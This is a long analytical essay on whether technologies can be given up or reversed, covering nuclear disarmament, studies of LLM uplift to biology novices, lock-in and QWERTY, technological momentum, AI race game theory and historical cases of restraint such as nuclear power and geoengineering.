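The NNSA wanted to avoid losing know-how, but the loss could help anyone planning nuclear disarmament by making disarmament harder to reverse. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), the American writer Jonathan Schell accepted that disarmament would leave the knowledge of how to make the weapons in place. In *The Abolition* (1984), he proposed that countries with no warheads could deter one another through their ability to make them. If one country secretly rebuilt its weapons, others could rebuild theirs in response, and that prospect might deter it from cheating.

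The economist Thomas Schelling objected, in *A World without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009), that countries in this position would keep plans to rearm at very short notice. In a crisis each would fear finishing second, and the race to rebuild could be more dangerous than the arsenals had been. Schell's idea also conflicts with the aim of making disarmament irreversible. To deter cheating with the threat of rebuilding, a country has to keep its designers in practice and its factories ready, which makes disarmament easier to reverse.

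Ritchie argues that no process can guarantee that a country will never rearm, since a sufficiently determined government could probably do so, whatever the time and cost. Disarmament can therefore only be more or less irreversible. How irreversible it is depends on what happens to four elements that a nuclear-armed state has to hold together, and he uses the United States after the Cold War to show how each can begin to deteriorate.

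| Element | What it includes | What happened in the United States in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Factories, equipment, nuclear material | Safety and environmental problems closed plants or halted their work |
| Skills | Explicit and tacit knowledge | Laboratories struggled to recruit, and staff had fewer chances to practise design |
| Meanings | Beliefs about what the weapons are for | The Soviet threat, which had justified the arsenal, disappeared |
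| Institutions | Organisations, careers, routines | Senior officials lost interest, and ambitious officers avoided nuclear careers |

If a country stops making or using a technology but keeps all four elements, the decline is weak, and reversing it may be easy. In strong decline, the elements have decayed or the connections between them have broken, and anyone who wants the technology back has to reassemble it from what remains. Changed meanings may last longest. Ritchie compares nuclear weapons with slavery and chemical warfare, which a country like Britain would now find very hard to make respectable again, even if it were physically able to bring them back.

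Ritchie's most useful evidence concerns nuclear testing, which the United States stopped but tried to stay ready to resume. A 1993 presidential directive required the country to be able to conduct an underground test within two to three years of a decision. The test site ran exercises and kept a list of retired staff it could call on. Nevertheless, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory concluded in a 2021 study that the country would struggle to meet this timetable, because the teams had dispersed and much of the equipment had fallen out of use. A former Los Alamos official said that testing would "in essence have to be reinvented, not simply resumed." Ritchie infers that a disarmed country would find it hard to stay ready to rebuild, especially once most of its people saw the weapons as illegitimate. If he is right, Schell's form of deterrence would weaken with time.

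The inference is reasonable, but the American case supports it only in part. Running a complicated test is different from building a working bomb, and a country might rebuild an old, proven design without testing it. The United States also reversed much of the decline by spending heavily on its laboratories, which shows that a rich country can stop the process if it still wants the weapons. Ritchie calls his analysis speculative because no established nuclear-armed state has disarmed, and South Africa, the nearest case, had only a small arsenal. Countries that kept their nuclear power stations would also have a head start, so a treaty could leave some of its members much closer to a bomb than others.

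Breaking up a weapons programme also carries the risk that its staff will take their skills to someone else. When the Soviet Union collapsed, the US government feared that unemployed weapons scientists would do this. It helped pay for civilian research and new jobs for them, as well as for dismantling missiles and guarding nuclear material. For know-how to fade after a programme ends, the people who have it need other work until they retire.

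### Whether AI can supply the missing skill

Lost know-how would be much less of an obstacle if a machine could teach the skills that documents leave out, or replace them. MacKenzie and Spinardi describe tacit knowledge as a major barrier to artificial intelligence, but they also point out that less of a skill remains tacit as people put more of it into words or build it into machines. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can answer a beginner's questions as they arise and suggest what went wrong, as an experienced colleague would. It learns about a craft mainly from what practitioners have written or recorded, but that may include a great deal that no manual contains.

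The best evidence comes from biology, where researchers can give novices harmless tasks that require skills similar to those needed for dangerous ones. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a 2025 experiment that randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory either with LLMs or with only the ordinary internet. Of those with LLMs, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. That is about four people against five, in groups of nearly equal size, so the comparison could have revealed only a very large effect. For individual tasks, the researchers estimated that LLMs made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have somewhat reduced a novice's chances of success, or more than doubled them.

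*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to LLMs raised novices' accuracy on written questions and coding problems in biology from about 5% to over 17%. On several of the tests, novices with LLMs came close to experts or beat them. The contrast with the laboratory trial is what one would expect if LLMs supply explicit knowledge more readily than manual skill. The contrast does not prove this, because the two studies used different people and tasks, and the laboratory estimate is too imprecise to exclude a substantial benefit.

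The laboratory trial does not show what later models can do. It tested systems available in mid-2025, and AI has improved considerably since then. A newer model might be better at working out from a photograph or a description why an experiment had failed, which a novice usually needs a supervisor to do. The trial is also a poor guide to how much AI would help a government revive a nuclear weapons programme, because the participants had little training and a government would employ trained engineers. Engineers might get more out of an AI system because they would know what to ask and could recognise a bad answer, or less because they already knew most of what it could tell them. In either case, they would still have to obtain the nuclear material.

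## How a course of action becomes costly to change

A technology usually becomes more expensive to abandon as people use it, because they train on it, buy equipment that fits it and build organisations around it. Lack of knowledge has little to do with this. Residents of a suburb built around the car, for example, would find it expensive to switch to buses even though they know how buses work.

Economists use the term "lock-in" for one way a course of action becomes costly to change. When each new adopter gains by joining the leading option, leaving it becomes costly.

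### Arthur's model

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist Brian Arthur illustrated lock-in with an imagined island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Drivers don't mind which side they use, but they all want to be on the same side as everyone else. Once one side happens to have enough more drivers than the other, the rest join it. Nobody can predict which side will win, and it may not be the better one. After it has won, small payments to individual drivers would not persuade them to switch.

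*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models the same process with two new technologies, A and B. People arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses a technology and keeps it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, perhaps because its makers learn from experience.

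In *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, someone who prefers technology B values A at a, plus s for each earlier adopter of A, and values B at b, plus s for each earlier adopter of B. She will choose A once its lead in adopters exceeds (b − a)/s. If she prefers B by 10 and each earlier adopter adds 2, she will choose A once it leads by more than 5 adopters. From then on, both those who prefer A and those who prefer B choose A, so its lead can only grow.

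If the other group prefers A equally strongly, each technology begins with an even chance of taking the market. If luck in the first few choices puts A three adopters ahead, its chance of winning rises to 78%, assuming that anyone who is indifferent tosses a coin.

Now suppose that A leads by 20 adopters, which makes it worth 40 more to someone who would otherwise prefer B by 10. She is then better off with A by 30, so only a subsidy above 30 would persuade her to choose B. Reversal is therefore still possible after lock-in, at the cost of the subsidy.

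Switching the whole market to another technology costs much more than winning back one person. A government could pay each newcomer just enough to choose B, until B is far enough ahead to attract everyone without subsidy. If it starts when A and B are level, it will spend about 15 on average, because half the newcomers want B anyway and the others need smaller payments each time. If it starts when A leads by 20, it must at first pay more than 30 to each newcomer who prefers B and more than 50 to each who prefers A, and it will spend about 445 in total. Arthur therefore advised a government with a clear favourite to support it from the start. He also warned that a large subsidy given later, to keep two technologies in balance, could drive out the leader instead.

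The model assumes that nobody can wait, set prices or coordinate with others, and that each extra adopter always adds to a technology's benefit. Arthur noted that if this benefit levels off, the two technologies may share the market. Coordinated action can also bring about changes that payments to individuals cannot. In September 1967, after years of preparation, Sweden moved all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right in one night, so no driver had to switch before the others.

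### The QWERTY keyboard

The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard layout. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer whose early typewriters jammed when the metal bars carrying the letters collided. He rearranged an alphabetical keyboard to reduce the jamming, and the arms maker Remington took on his machine in 1873. At the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival firms soon sold typewriters with a more sensible layout and without the bars that jammed.

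David attributes the outcome to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s. People first learned it on Remington's keyboard. Employers wanted machines that trained typists could use, and new typists wanted to learn the keyboard that employers had. Typists could not easily retrain, but manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of the rival designs began to offer QWERTY too.

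This explains why the layout lasted, but David also made the stronger claim that the industry had settled on the "wrong system". He relied on US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which reportedly showed that retraining typists on the keyboard August Dvorak designed in the 1930s would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work. The Library of Congress (2023) puts the reported increase in production at about 74%.

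Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that there was "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior. They cited ergonomic studies that found Dvorak's layout about 2% to 6% faster. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, report that Dvorak, then a naval officer, conducted and wrote up the Navy's 1944 study himself, while he stood to earn licence fees from his patent. In 1956, the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for the US government, published a test on twenty typists. Those using Dvorak's layout were less accurate, and the lead researcher advised against adopting it. A test this small cannot settle the question, but it should have shown a gain as large as the one the Navy reported.

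Galbraith and Kay go further and argue that QWERTY was an excellent design. On an early Remington, a typist copying a 145,000-word book by Mark Twain would have struck neighbouring bars in succession only 146 times, compared with 2,358 times if the machine had used Dvorak's layout. This shows that Sholes dealt well with jamming, but computers have no bars to jam. Galbraith and Kay also point out that computer users can rearrange their keys with software, yet almost all keep QWERTY. That is better evidence, although anyone who switches must relearn how to type and will find QWERTY on every other keyboard she uses. Kay's earlier *Separating Myth from Probability* (2011) found strong support for David and Arthur's view that the keyboard's course depended on historical circumstances. The two findings are compatible, since a layout can suit its first machine well and still owe its later dominance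 to history.

### How common bad lock-in is

The dispute over typewriters was partly political, because governments have more reason to intervene if markets often settle on bad standards. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis accept that early choices have lasting effects and that some look mistaken in hindsight. But they doubt that people often stay with an inferior technology when someone knows of a better one and could feasibly arrange a switch, because arranging it would usually be profitable.

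They illustrate this with one of Arthur's own examples, in which the first adopter would get 10 from A and only 4 from B, although B would be better for everyone if more than thirty people used it. Arthur's adopters choose A and never leave it. But if someone owns B and expects a hundred adopters, she can subsidise the first few and recover the money from the rest. By their figures, the owner of B could profitably spend up to 2,090 on these subsidies, and the owner of A only 1,450. This works only if B has an owner who foresees its success and can afford to wait.

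Buyers can switch from an early leader to a rival, as they did in home video. Sony began selling its Betamax recorder in 1975 and had the US market almost to itself for nearly two years. The rival VHS format used a larger cassette that could hold a longer recording. RCA began selling VHS machines in the summer of 1977, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) also quotes a 2009 study by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who ran laboratory markets and found none that stayed with an inferior product. However, switching did not require their participants to give up years of training.

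On the other side, Cowan (1990) argues in *Nuclear Power Reactors* that light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant, dominate nuclear power although experts consider them inferior to other designs. The US Navy had developed them for submarines, and they were entrenched by the time other types were ready for the civilian market. It is hard to be sure that the alternatives were better, because nobody has built and improved them on the same scale. The same uncertainty applies to steam cars, which Arthur thought might have surpassed petrol cars if engineers had developed them as much.

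Liebowitz and Margolis make the stronger case about QWERTY, and they are probably right that there are few proven cases of avoidable lock-in to an inferior technology. But their question is whether markets make mistakes, and they see no mistake when switching would cost more than it is worth. That cost still matters to whether a technology can be reversed, and neither side denies that it exists.

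### Technological momentum

Arthur's adopters are separate individuals who happen to make the same choice. An electricity network or an arms industry also has organisations that plan its growth and people whose careers depend on it. As equipment, trained people, organisations and interests grow up around such a system, it tends to keep going in the same direction. The American historian Thomas Hughes called this tendency "technological momentum".

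One of Hughes's examples, from a 1969 essay, was the German chemical industry. Before the First World War, BASF had learned to make ammonia from hydrogen and nitrogen at very high pressure, and wartime demand for explosives led it to build huge plants. When peace came, it needed a new use for its high-pressure equipment and the engineers who knew how to work with it. It turned to making methanol and then, as part of IG Farben, to making petrol from coal. The price of oil fell, and the synthetic petrol could not compete. In December 1933 the company signed an agreement under which the new Nazi government guaranteed a price for the petrol. Hughes thought the company's earlier commitment to the process helped explain why it signed, though he did not think it made the agreement inevitable.

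Momentum differs from technological determinism, the belief that technology causes social change and that society can only adapt. In a later essay, *Technological Momentum* (1994), Hughes argued that technology and society shape each other. People can shape a young system fairly easily, whereas a large, mature one does more to shape the society around it. Even then, people can change its direction if they act on several of its parts. Hughes pointed to American car manufacturers, which had long specialised in large vehicles that used a lot of fuel and began to change in the 1970s under pressure from oil prices, new laws and foreign competition.

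Hughes's idea of momentum is useful as a list of what a government would have to deal with to end an established technology. For example, the government would have to find other work for the engineers as well as close the plants. The idea is weaker as an explanation, because Hughes offered no way to measure momentum. A historian can easily say that a system had a lot of it after seeing that the system was hard to stop.

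### Sunk costs

People often defend a project by pointing to what they have already spent on it. Money that no decision can recover is a sunk cost, and it is no reason to continue. Suppose a company has spent £800 million on a plant, needs another £300 million to finish it, and expects the finished plant to earn £200 million after running costs. The company should stop, because finishing would lose a further £100 million. The same would be true if it had spent only £8 million. If the plant would instead earn £400 million, the company should finish it, even though the project as a whole would lose £700 million.

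Past spending matters in another way, because it may leave behind something useful. Liebowitz and Margolis observe that a firm will keep using an old plant as long as running it costs less than building and running a new one. If each unit of output costs £60 in running costs at the old plant, but £40 in running costs and £30 in building costs at a better one, the firm will keep the old plant. This advantage disappears when the old plant wears out. A commitment based on equipment can therefore become cheaper to reverse as the equipment ages, and a government that ends the use of a technology as its plants come up for replacement will destroy less value than one that closes them early.

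Sunk costs also change what owners will lobby for. Before a company has spent anything on a plant, a ban costs it little because it can invest the money elsewhere. Once the plant is built and has no other use, a ban takes away everything the plant would have earned. The owners of the £400 million plant would have been better off never starting it, but now that they have it, they could rationally spend up to £400 million to keep it legal. Workers who have trained for the plant and towns that depend on its wages have similar reasons to resist a ban. UNEP met this kind of opposition from lead producers during its campaign against leaded petrol.

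A government can sometimes overcome such opposition by compensating the people who would lose. It may be less willing to do so if it also fears that a rival country will carry on.

### Choosing before the harms are known

If commitments grow in this way, the best time to influence a technology is at the beginning. The American political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that people have by far the widest choice when they first introduce a technology, and that most of this freedom disappears once they have bought equipment, invested money and formed habits. The choice covers both whether to have the technology at all and what form it should take. Winner compared these decisions to passing laws that will govern people for generations, and thought they deserved as much public attention.

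In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easy to control early in its life, but people do not yet know enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become costly and slow.

Leaded petrol fits the second half of the dilemma better than the first. By the 1970s it was in almost every car, and ending its use took another half-century. But public health experts had warned at a US government conference in 1925, two years after it went on sale, that it might poison the public. They could not prove it, and the manufacturer, which had suspended sales in May 1925, resumed them in 1926. In cases like this, people have some evidence early on and must decide how much they need before they act.

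Collingridge proposed that when people cannot foresee the consequences of a decision, they should prefer options they can correct later. He did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. His approach means looking for mistakes after the decision and choosing technologies that people can change quickly and cheaply. For example, a country that expects to need more electricity could build one very large power station over ten years, or several small ones in succession. If demand turns out lower than expected, the country can cancel the later small stations, but a half-built large station would be useless.

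This flexibility has drawbacks. The large station may produce cheaper electricity, and a country that keeps several technologies in use gives up some of the benefits of a common standard. Arthur similarly thought that exploring many untried technologies had drawbacks just as obvious as those of being locked in to a poor one. Collingridge's advice is most useful when mistakes show up early and people can repair the damage. It would have helped less with lead, because even changing fuel overnight would not have undone the harm to children who had already been exposed.

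## Whether competition makes a technology inevitable

Winner and Collingridge both assumed that people have a real choice about a technology while it is new. Some technological determinists deny this. They argue that technology follows a fixed course, because anyone who turns down a useful technology will lose to a rival who adopts it. This is an inevitability claim, meaning a claim that a technology will arrive, or come into use, whatever anyone decides.

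### The case for inevitability

In 1922, the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Four astronomers observed sunspots in 1611. Newton and Leibniz both devised calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Ogburn argued that this happens because an invention mostly combines things that already exist. The telegraph, for example, combined electricity, coils, batteries and a code. Once the parts are available, several people may see how to combine them.

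The sociologist Robert K. Merton called independent discovery by several people "the dominant pattern rather than a subsidiary one". *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) quotes him in support of a much broader claim, that physical constraints and economic incentives will lead humanity to develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, in roughly the same way", whatever it chooses. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

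Barnett and colleagues add that societies with no contact have often developed similar technologies. The Spanish who reached Mexico in 1519 found that the Aztecs also had irrigated farming, cities with rectangular street grids, and standing armies. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where bans are barriers that delay the water but cannot keep it from the valley floor. They apply this above all to technologies that offer "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". They think AI is one of these, and that any country that rejects it will soon fall far behind.

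Bostrom (2009) gives a more careful version in *The Future of Humanity*. His "technological completion conjecture" states that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", then "all important basic capabilities ...". He argues that a capability may eventually be obtained even if nobody funds the field, because progress elsewhere opens another route to it or makes the neglected technology so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough.

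### What simultaneous invention shows

Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone on 14 February 1876, the same day that Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice describing an almost identical design. Without Bell, people would probably have had the telephone at about the same time. Persuading one inventor to stop will therefore seldom prevent an invention.

A joint decision to stop, unlike one inventor's, can bind every competitor. Bell and Gray both lived in the United States, so a law against telephones there would have applied to both. Inventors tend to reach the same result at about the same time because they rely on the same scientific knowledge, equipment and customers, and losing any of these would hold them all back.

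Ogburn and Thomas's list cannot show how often such decisions succeed, because it contains only things that people invented and so leaves out any technology that everyone decided against. Some of the entries are also far from simultaneous. Gregor Mendel presented his laws of heredity in 1865, and three other scientists rediscovered them in 1900. The list credits the principle of hydrostatics to both Archimedes and Simon Stevin, who lived about eighteen centuries apart.

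Valuable inventions can go undeveloped for a long time even when nobody opposes them. Grace (2022) points out in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn the mould into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time.

The argument from isolated societies has exceptions too. Drago, who co-founded the AI company Workshop Labs, notes in *Technocalvinism* that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but not on carts. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable animals, but Drago replies that people could have pushed barrows. The case shows that people can leave a useful technology unused for centuries. But other societies in the region had no carts either, so it doesn't show that people could do this against a rival that had the technology.

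### What "eventually" leaves open

Bostrom describes two ways his conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but remain too hard to develop, however long people tried. Or people might continue research but never develop a technology that they could have developed. Lasting restraint would have this second result, so anyone who uses the conjecture to argue that a ban must fail is assuming that restraint will not last, which is what they need to prove.

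The condition about development efforts concerns research in general, so a world that banned one technology but continued developing the rest would still meet it. The conjecture therefore predicts that someone would eventually obtain the banned capability, though this could take ten years or a thousand. Barnett and colleagues also allow that governments may be able to delay a transformative technology or regulate its use.

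Grace thinks that people who call delay futile often treat a temporary delay as no delay at all. She argues that even a year could matter, because relations between countries change, public opinion can shift quickly, and some of the world's eight billion people could use the year to work on making the technology safer.

The conjecture is also about capabilities, and people can often get the same capability in more than one way. Car engines, for example, still run well now that drivers no longer use leaded petrol. Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability does not imply using it in a particular way, or at all. Even if he is right about what people will one day be able to do, they still have to decide which commitments to make.

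### "If we do not build it, someone else will"

People who work on a dangerous technology often justify their work by saying that someone else would build the technology if they did not. Whether this is a good reason depends on what each side stands to gain. Suppose that governments A and B must each choose between restraint and racing to build a new technology, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives A's payoffs, where higher is better, and B's payoffs are symmetric.

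| What the governments do | A's payoff in an ordinary race | A's payoff if the racer shares the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 3 | 3 |
| A races alone | 4 | 2.5 |
| B races alone | 1 | 1 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |

In the ordinary race, A should race whatever B does. Racing gives A 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

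Now suppose that the technology might cause an accident that harms its own maker, so that racing alone yields only 2.5. If B holds back, A now does better by holding back too. If A thinks that B will hold back with probability p, A expects 1 + 2p from restraint and 2 + 0.5p from racing. Restraint is better if p is above two-thirds, so joint restraint is stable once each government trusts the other enough. But joint racing is also stable, because a government that expects its rival to race does better by racing.

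Verification can have a similar effect even when the racer is in no danger. In the ordinary race, each government might have a 75% chance of catching a secret racer in time to start racing itself. Cheating against a government that would otherwise hold back would then yield 4 a quarter of the time and 2 the rest, an average of 2.5. The government being cheated would average 1.75 instead of 1. Each government would then have reason to hold back if it thought the other was at least one-third likely to keep its word. This works only if the government that detects cheating can still catch up. If the first to build the technology would gain a permanent lead, inspectors would have to find the project well before it succeeded.

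Trust is harder with more rivals because the chance that at least one acts grows with their number, as in the unilateralist's curse. If ten rivals must all hold back, and each decides independently, A needs to be about 96% sure that each one will hold back to be two-thirds sure that they all will.

### How dangerous the technology would have to be

Grace compares similar games to argue that AI may not be an arms race in this sense. In her version of an arms race, a player loses 1 unit by building, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does. She then supposes that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both players instead lose 10 units. Each player now does best by doing what the other does. If the other player doesn't build, building brings an average loss of 1 unit, while not building brings no loss. If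 the other player builds, building brings an average loss of 6 units, while not building brings a loss of 10.

With these payoffs, building is the better choice whatever the other player does if the chance of disaster is below 45%, and never the better choice if it is above 90%. In between, joint restraint and joint building are both stable. Grace made up the numbers for illustration, and the 45% threshold depends heavily on how bad the disaster would be. If each player lost 100 units in a disaster instead of 10, building alone would stop being the better choice once the chance of disaster passed about 8%.

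She also tried a more detailed model in which two players divide their effort between building AI and making it safe. In one version, unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of leaving the world stuck with mediocre values. One player puts all its effort into being first, but benefits from half of the other's safety work. The other player still does best by putting all its effort into safety, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than a chance of winning without much safety. Grace says her models are flawed in many ways, but they show that racing is not always the best response to a rival who is racing.

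The players' choices depend on how dangerous they believe the technology is, and they may disagree. A government that thinks disaster is very unlikely will race, even if its rival is right to be afraid. Barnett and colleagues consider what a country would lose by falling behind, but not a danger that the leading country would share. They therefore assume rather than show that AI is a prisoner's dilemma.

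Joint restraint does not always require a treaty. Grace observes that almost nobody eats sand, and no agreement is needed because almost nobody wants to. Similarly, most governments might decide not to build a certain kind of AI if good information convinced them that it would probably destroy its makers. Countries may also adopt similar laws separately because they have similar interests. Kulveit, writing on the forum LessWrong, objects to the Mechanize essay on related grounds. He concedes that humanity is not very coordinated at present, but argues that it could become more so, and that a coordinated civilisation could choose among technologies.

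### Whether AI is a special case

Barnett and colleagues think the true test of whether competition makes a technology inevitable is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to limit them. They give less weight to nuclear power and human cloning, which societies have restrained. They argue that governments could easily restrict nuclear power because coal, oil and gas do the same job, and that human cloning has been feasible for only about a generation and would take decades to give any country an advantage. Defenders of this view can add that AI promises profits that nuclear weapons never earned, and that no technology people have given up offered so much profit and military power at once.

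This is a good reason not to assume that restraining AI would be as easy as restraining cloning, but it also weakens the essay's examples of failed control. Catholic monarchies tried to censor printing, Britain banned exports of industrial machinery, and the United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. None of those technologies offered what Barnett and colleagues expect from AI. In each case, a government was also trying to keep a technology from people who wanted it, without an agreement among those able to make it to give it up together, so the examples are better evidence about one-sided controls than about joint restraint. Great military value can encourage joint controls, because a government that fears a weapon has a reason to help keep it from others.

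Drago objects that the argument cannot be tested. If people give up a technology, the argument's defenders can always say that the technology's advantages were not decisive. They could answer this objection by naming the decisive technologies in advance, as Barnett and colleagues have done for AI. But their claim can only be tested in the future, so it cannot yet count as a lesson of history.

Drago's main example is renewable energy, which governments subsidised long before it could compete with fossil fuels. This is evidence against the claim that technologies must arrive in roughly the same order whatever people choose. It is weaker evidence that countries can forgo a decisive advantage, because they were replacing one source of power with another.

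### Why long-run forecasts cannot settle the matter

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) examines predictions that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks, will transform society. Fisher and Severini argue that anyone who makes such a prediction has to take a position on three questions that science cannot settle. The first is whether intelligence is possible without biology, and whether people could recognise it. The second is how far ahead anyone can usefully predict technology. The third is whether innovation will keep accelerating, continue steadily or slow down. A forecaster must be certain of all three answers to call the outcome inevitable. Someone who is 80% sure of each answer, and treats them as independent, should be only about 51% sure that all three are right.

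Fisher and Severini describe long-range forecasts that went wrong. In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal mining, predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis made the opposite mistake. He fitted internet use to a curve that levels off, and expected the share of people online to settle at around 72%. In the United States it has since passed 90%. While a trend is still rising, it is hard to tell whether it will accelerate or level off.

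AI systems have become far more capable since Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025, so it is harder now to doubt that machines can do much of what people call intelligent work. Their argument that nobody can be certain about the course of AI decades ahead still stands, but it also means that nobody can promise restraint would last that long. Uncertainty also does little to slow a race, because a government may think even a modest chance of a decisive advantage is worth pursuing.

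### How an inevitability claim can help to make itself true

Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors have come to believe it is. The shared-danger game above shows how this could happen. If each government thinks the other is 70% likely to hold back, both hold back, because 70% is above the two-thirds threshold. If someone then persuades them that nobody can stop the technology, and each lowers its estimate to 60%, both will race. Each can then point to the other's project as proof that the prediction was right. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, both would have raced even if nobody had persuaded them.

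The belief that a technology is inevitable can also discourage individuals from opposing it. A legislator who holds it has little reason to propose limits, and an engineer with doubts may decide that refusing to work on the technology would achieve nothing. Critics of inevitability claims often stress that people do have a choice. In an interview with the Carnegie Council, Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, argued that technology reflects deliberate decisions about what to build. *Keep the Future Human*, which proposes global limits on how capable and general AI may become, calls the inevitability of AGI "a choice masquerading as fate", though it accepts that such limits would need international cooperation.

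The Mechanize essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Drago thinks this undermines its argument, because people who really believed their cause was inevitable would not need to recruit for it. He compares them to Karl Marx, who called revolution a law of history but also wrote a pamphlet to help start one. The objection goes too far, because someone can consistently expect a thing to happen anyway and want it sooner, as Barnett and colleagues say they do. But their recruiting does imply that engineers' choices affect the timing, so engineers could also slow the work down by not joining.

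None of this proves that inevitability claims have sped up AI. A company may be building AI for the money even if it says it must do so because others will. Grace cites a British survey in which people felt they had no control over AI's development, which shows that the belief is common but not that it changes what companies or governments do. Better evidence would be internal records in which decision-makers wrote that they would have held back if they had expected their rivals to. Researchers could also run a game like the one above, tell some randomly chosen players that a race was inevitable, and see whether they raced more often.

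Another test is what happens when people learn that a rival is not racing. Fear of a German bomb was one of the main reasons the United States began building its own. In late 1944, American investigators in Europe found that Germany was far from having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he heard this, but almost all his colleagues stayed. Fear of a German bomb therefore can't explain why the work continued.

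## What happened when societies stopped or gave up a technology

Governments, companies and scientists have sometimes given up technologies they knew how to use and had reasons to want. Two groups of researchers have collected such cases, mostly involving older technologies, to learn whether anyone could hold back AI.

### Two collections of cases

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, compiled the larger collection. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he defines restraint as a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely from development, or at least from use, but his list also includes long delays and abandoned projects. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have scattered "death dust". A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early plan for something like the internet. For other cases, he cites treaties, cost,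 or quarrels between officials. In forum comments collected under the title *M.M.Maas*, he counts about 160 candidate cases and says that many need much more investigation. He describes his ratings of how strong the restraint was as subjective.

The other collection, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, uses a narrower criterion. It includes only cases in which someone had good reason to expect a large gain from a technology but held back because of harms that would not fall directly on them. That excludes a product its maker dropped because it lost money. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then picked promising ones to study, so they were looking for successes from the start. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases the group has investigated and about a dozen it has not. Jeffrey Heninger wrote up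 all three, which concern nuclear power, geoengineering and a method of testing vaccines.

Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) compares France, which gets 70% of its electricity from nuclear reactors, with Germany, which decided to close all of its reactors after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. He cites an estimate that closing half of them cost Germany about $3.4 billion a year in running costs and climate damage, and caused 1,100 early deaths a year from air pollution. The benefit from avoiding nuclear waste and the risk of accidents was about $0.2 billion a year.

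Heninger's figure for the United States is shakier. He calculates that the country could save $16 billion a year by replacing some of its coal power with nuclear, but this assumes looser regulation and much cheaper construction. The bank Lazard, which he also cites, put new nuclear power at $129 to $198 per megawatt-hour and coal at $65 to $159. At those prices, an American electricity company had little financial incentive to choose nuclear power, although Heninger would reply that regulation had made it so expensive.

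Italy rejected nuclear power for almost four decades. After the Chernobyl disaster, Italians voted against it in a 1987 referendum, and the country had shut its four reactors by 1990. Italy partly made up for the lost power by importing electricity, much of it from reactors in neighbouring countries. A later government planned new reactors, but 94% of voters rejected them in 2011. In September 2026 the Senate gave final approval to a law that prepares for a return to nuclear power. The law does not authorise any reactor, and the government still has to write rules on licensing, safety and waste, according to the Los Angeles Times' *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (2026).

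One geoengineering proposal is to cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Before 2006, scientists treated the subject as taboo and published only one or two papers a year on it. Then Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric scientist, published one, and by 2009 the annual number had passed fifty. Heninger found that opponents had since stopped both of the outdoor experiments researchers had attempted.

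That barrier has weakened. LatestLY's *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering* counts two small outdoor releases since 2008, in Russia and Britain, and describes an American start-up that says it has released 213 balloons of sulphur dioxide. POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing from the British Parliament's science office, reports that a government-sponsored funder will pay for five small outdoor experiments. The British government still opposes using the technique. Scientific disapproval seems to have worked less well on a company that didn't need grants or the respect of other scientists than on people who did.

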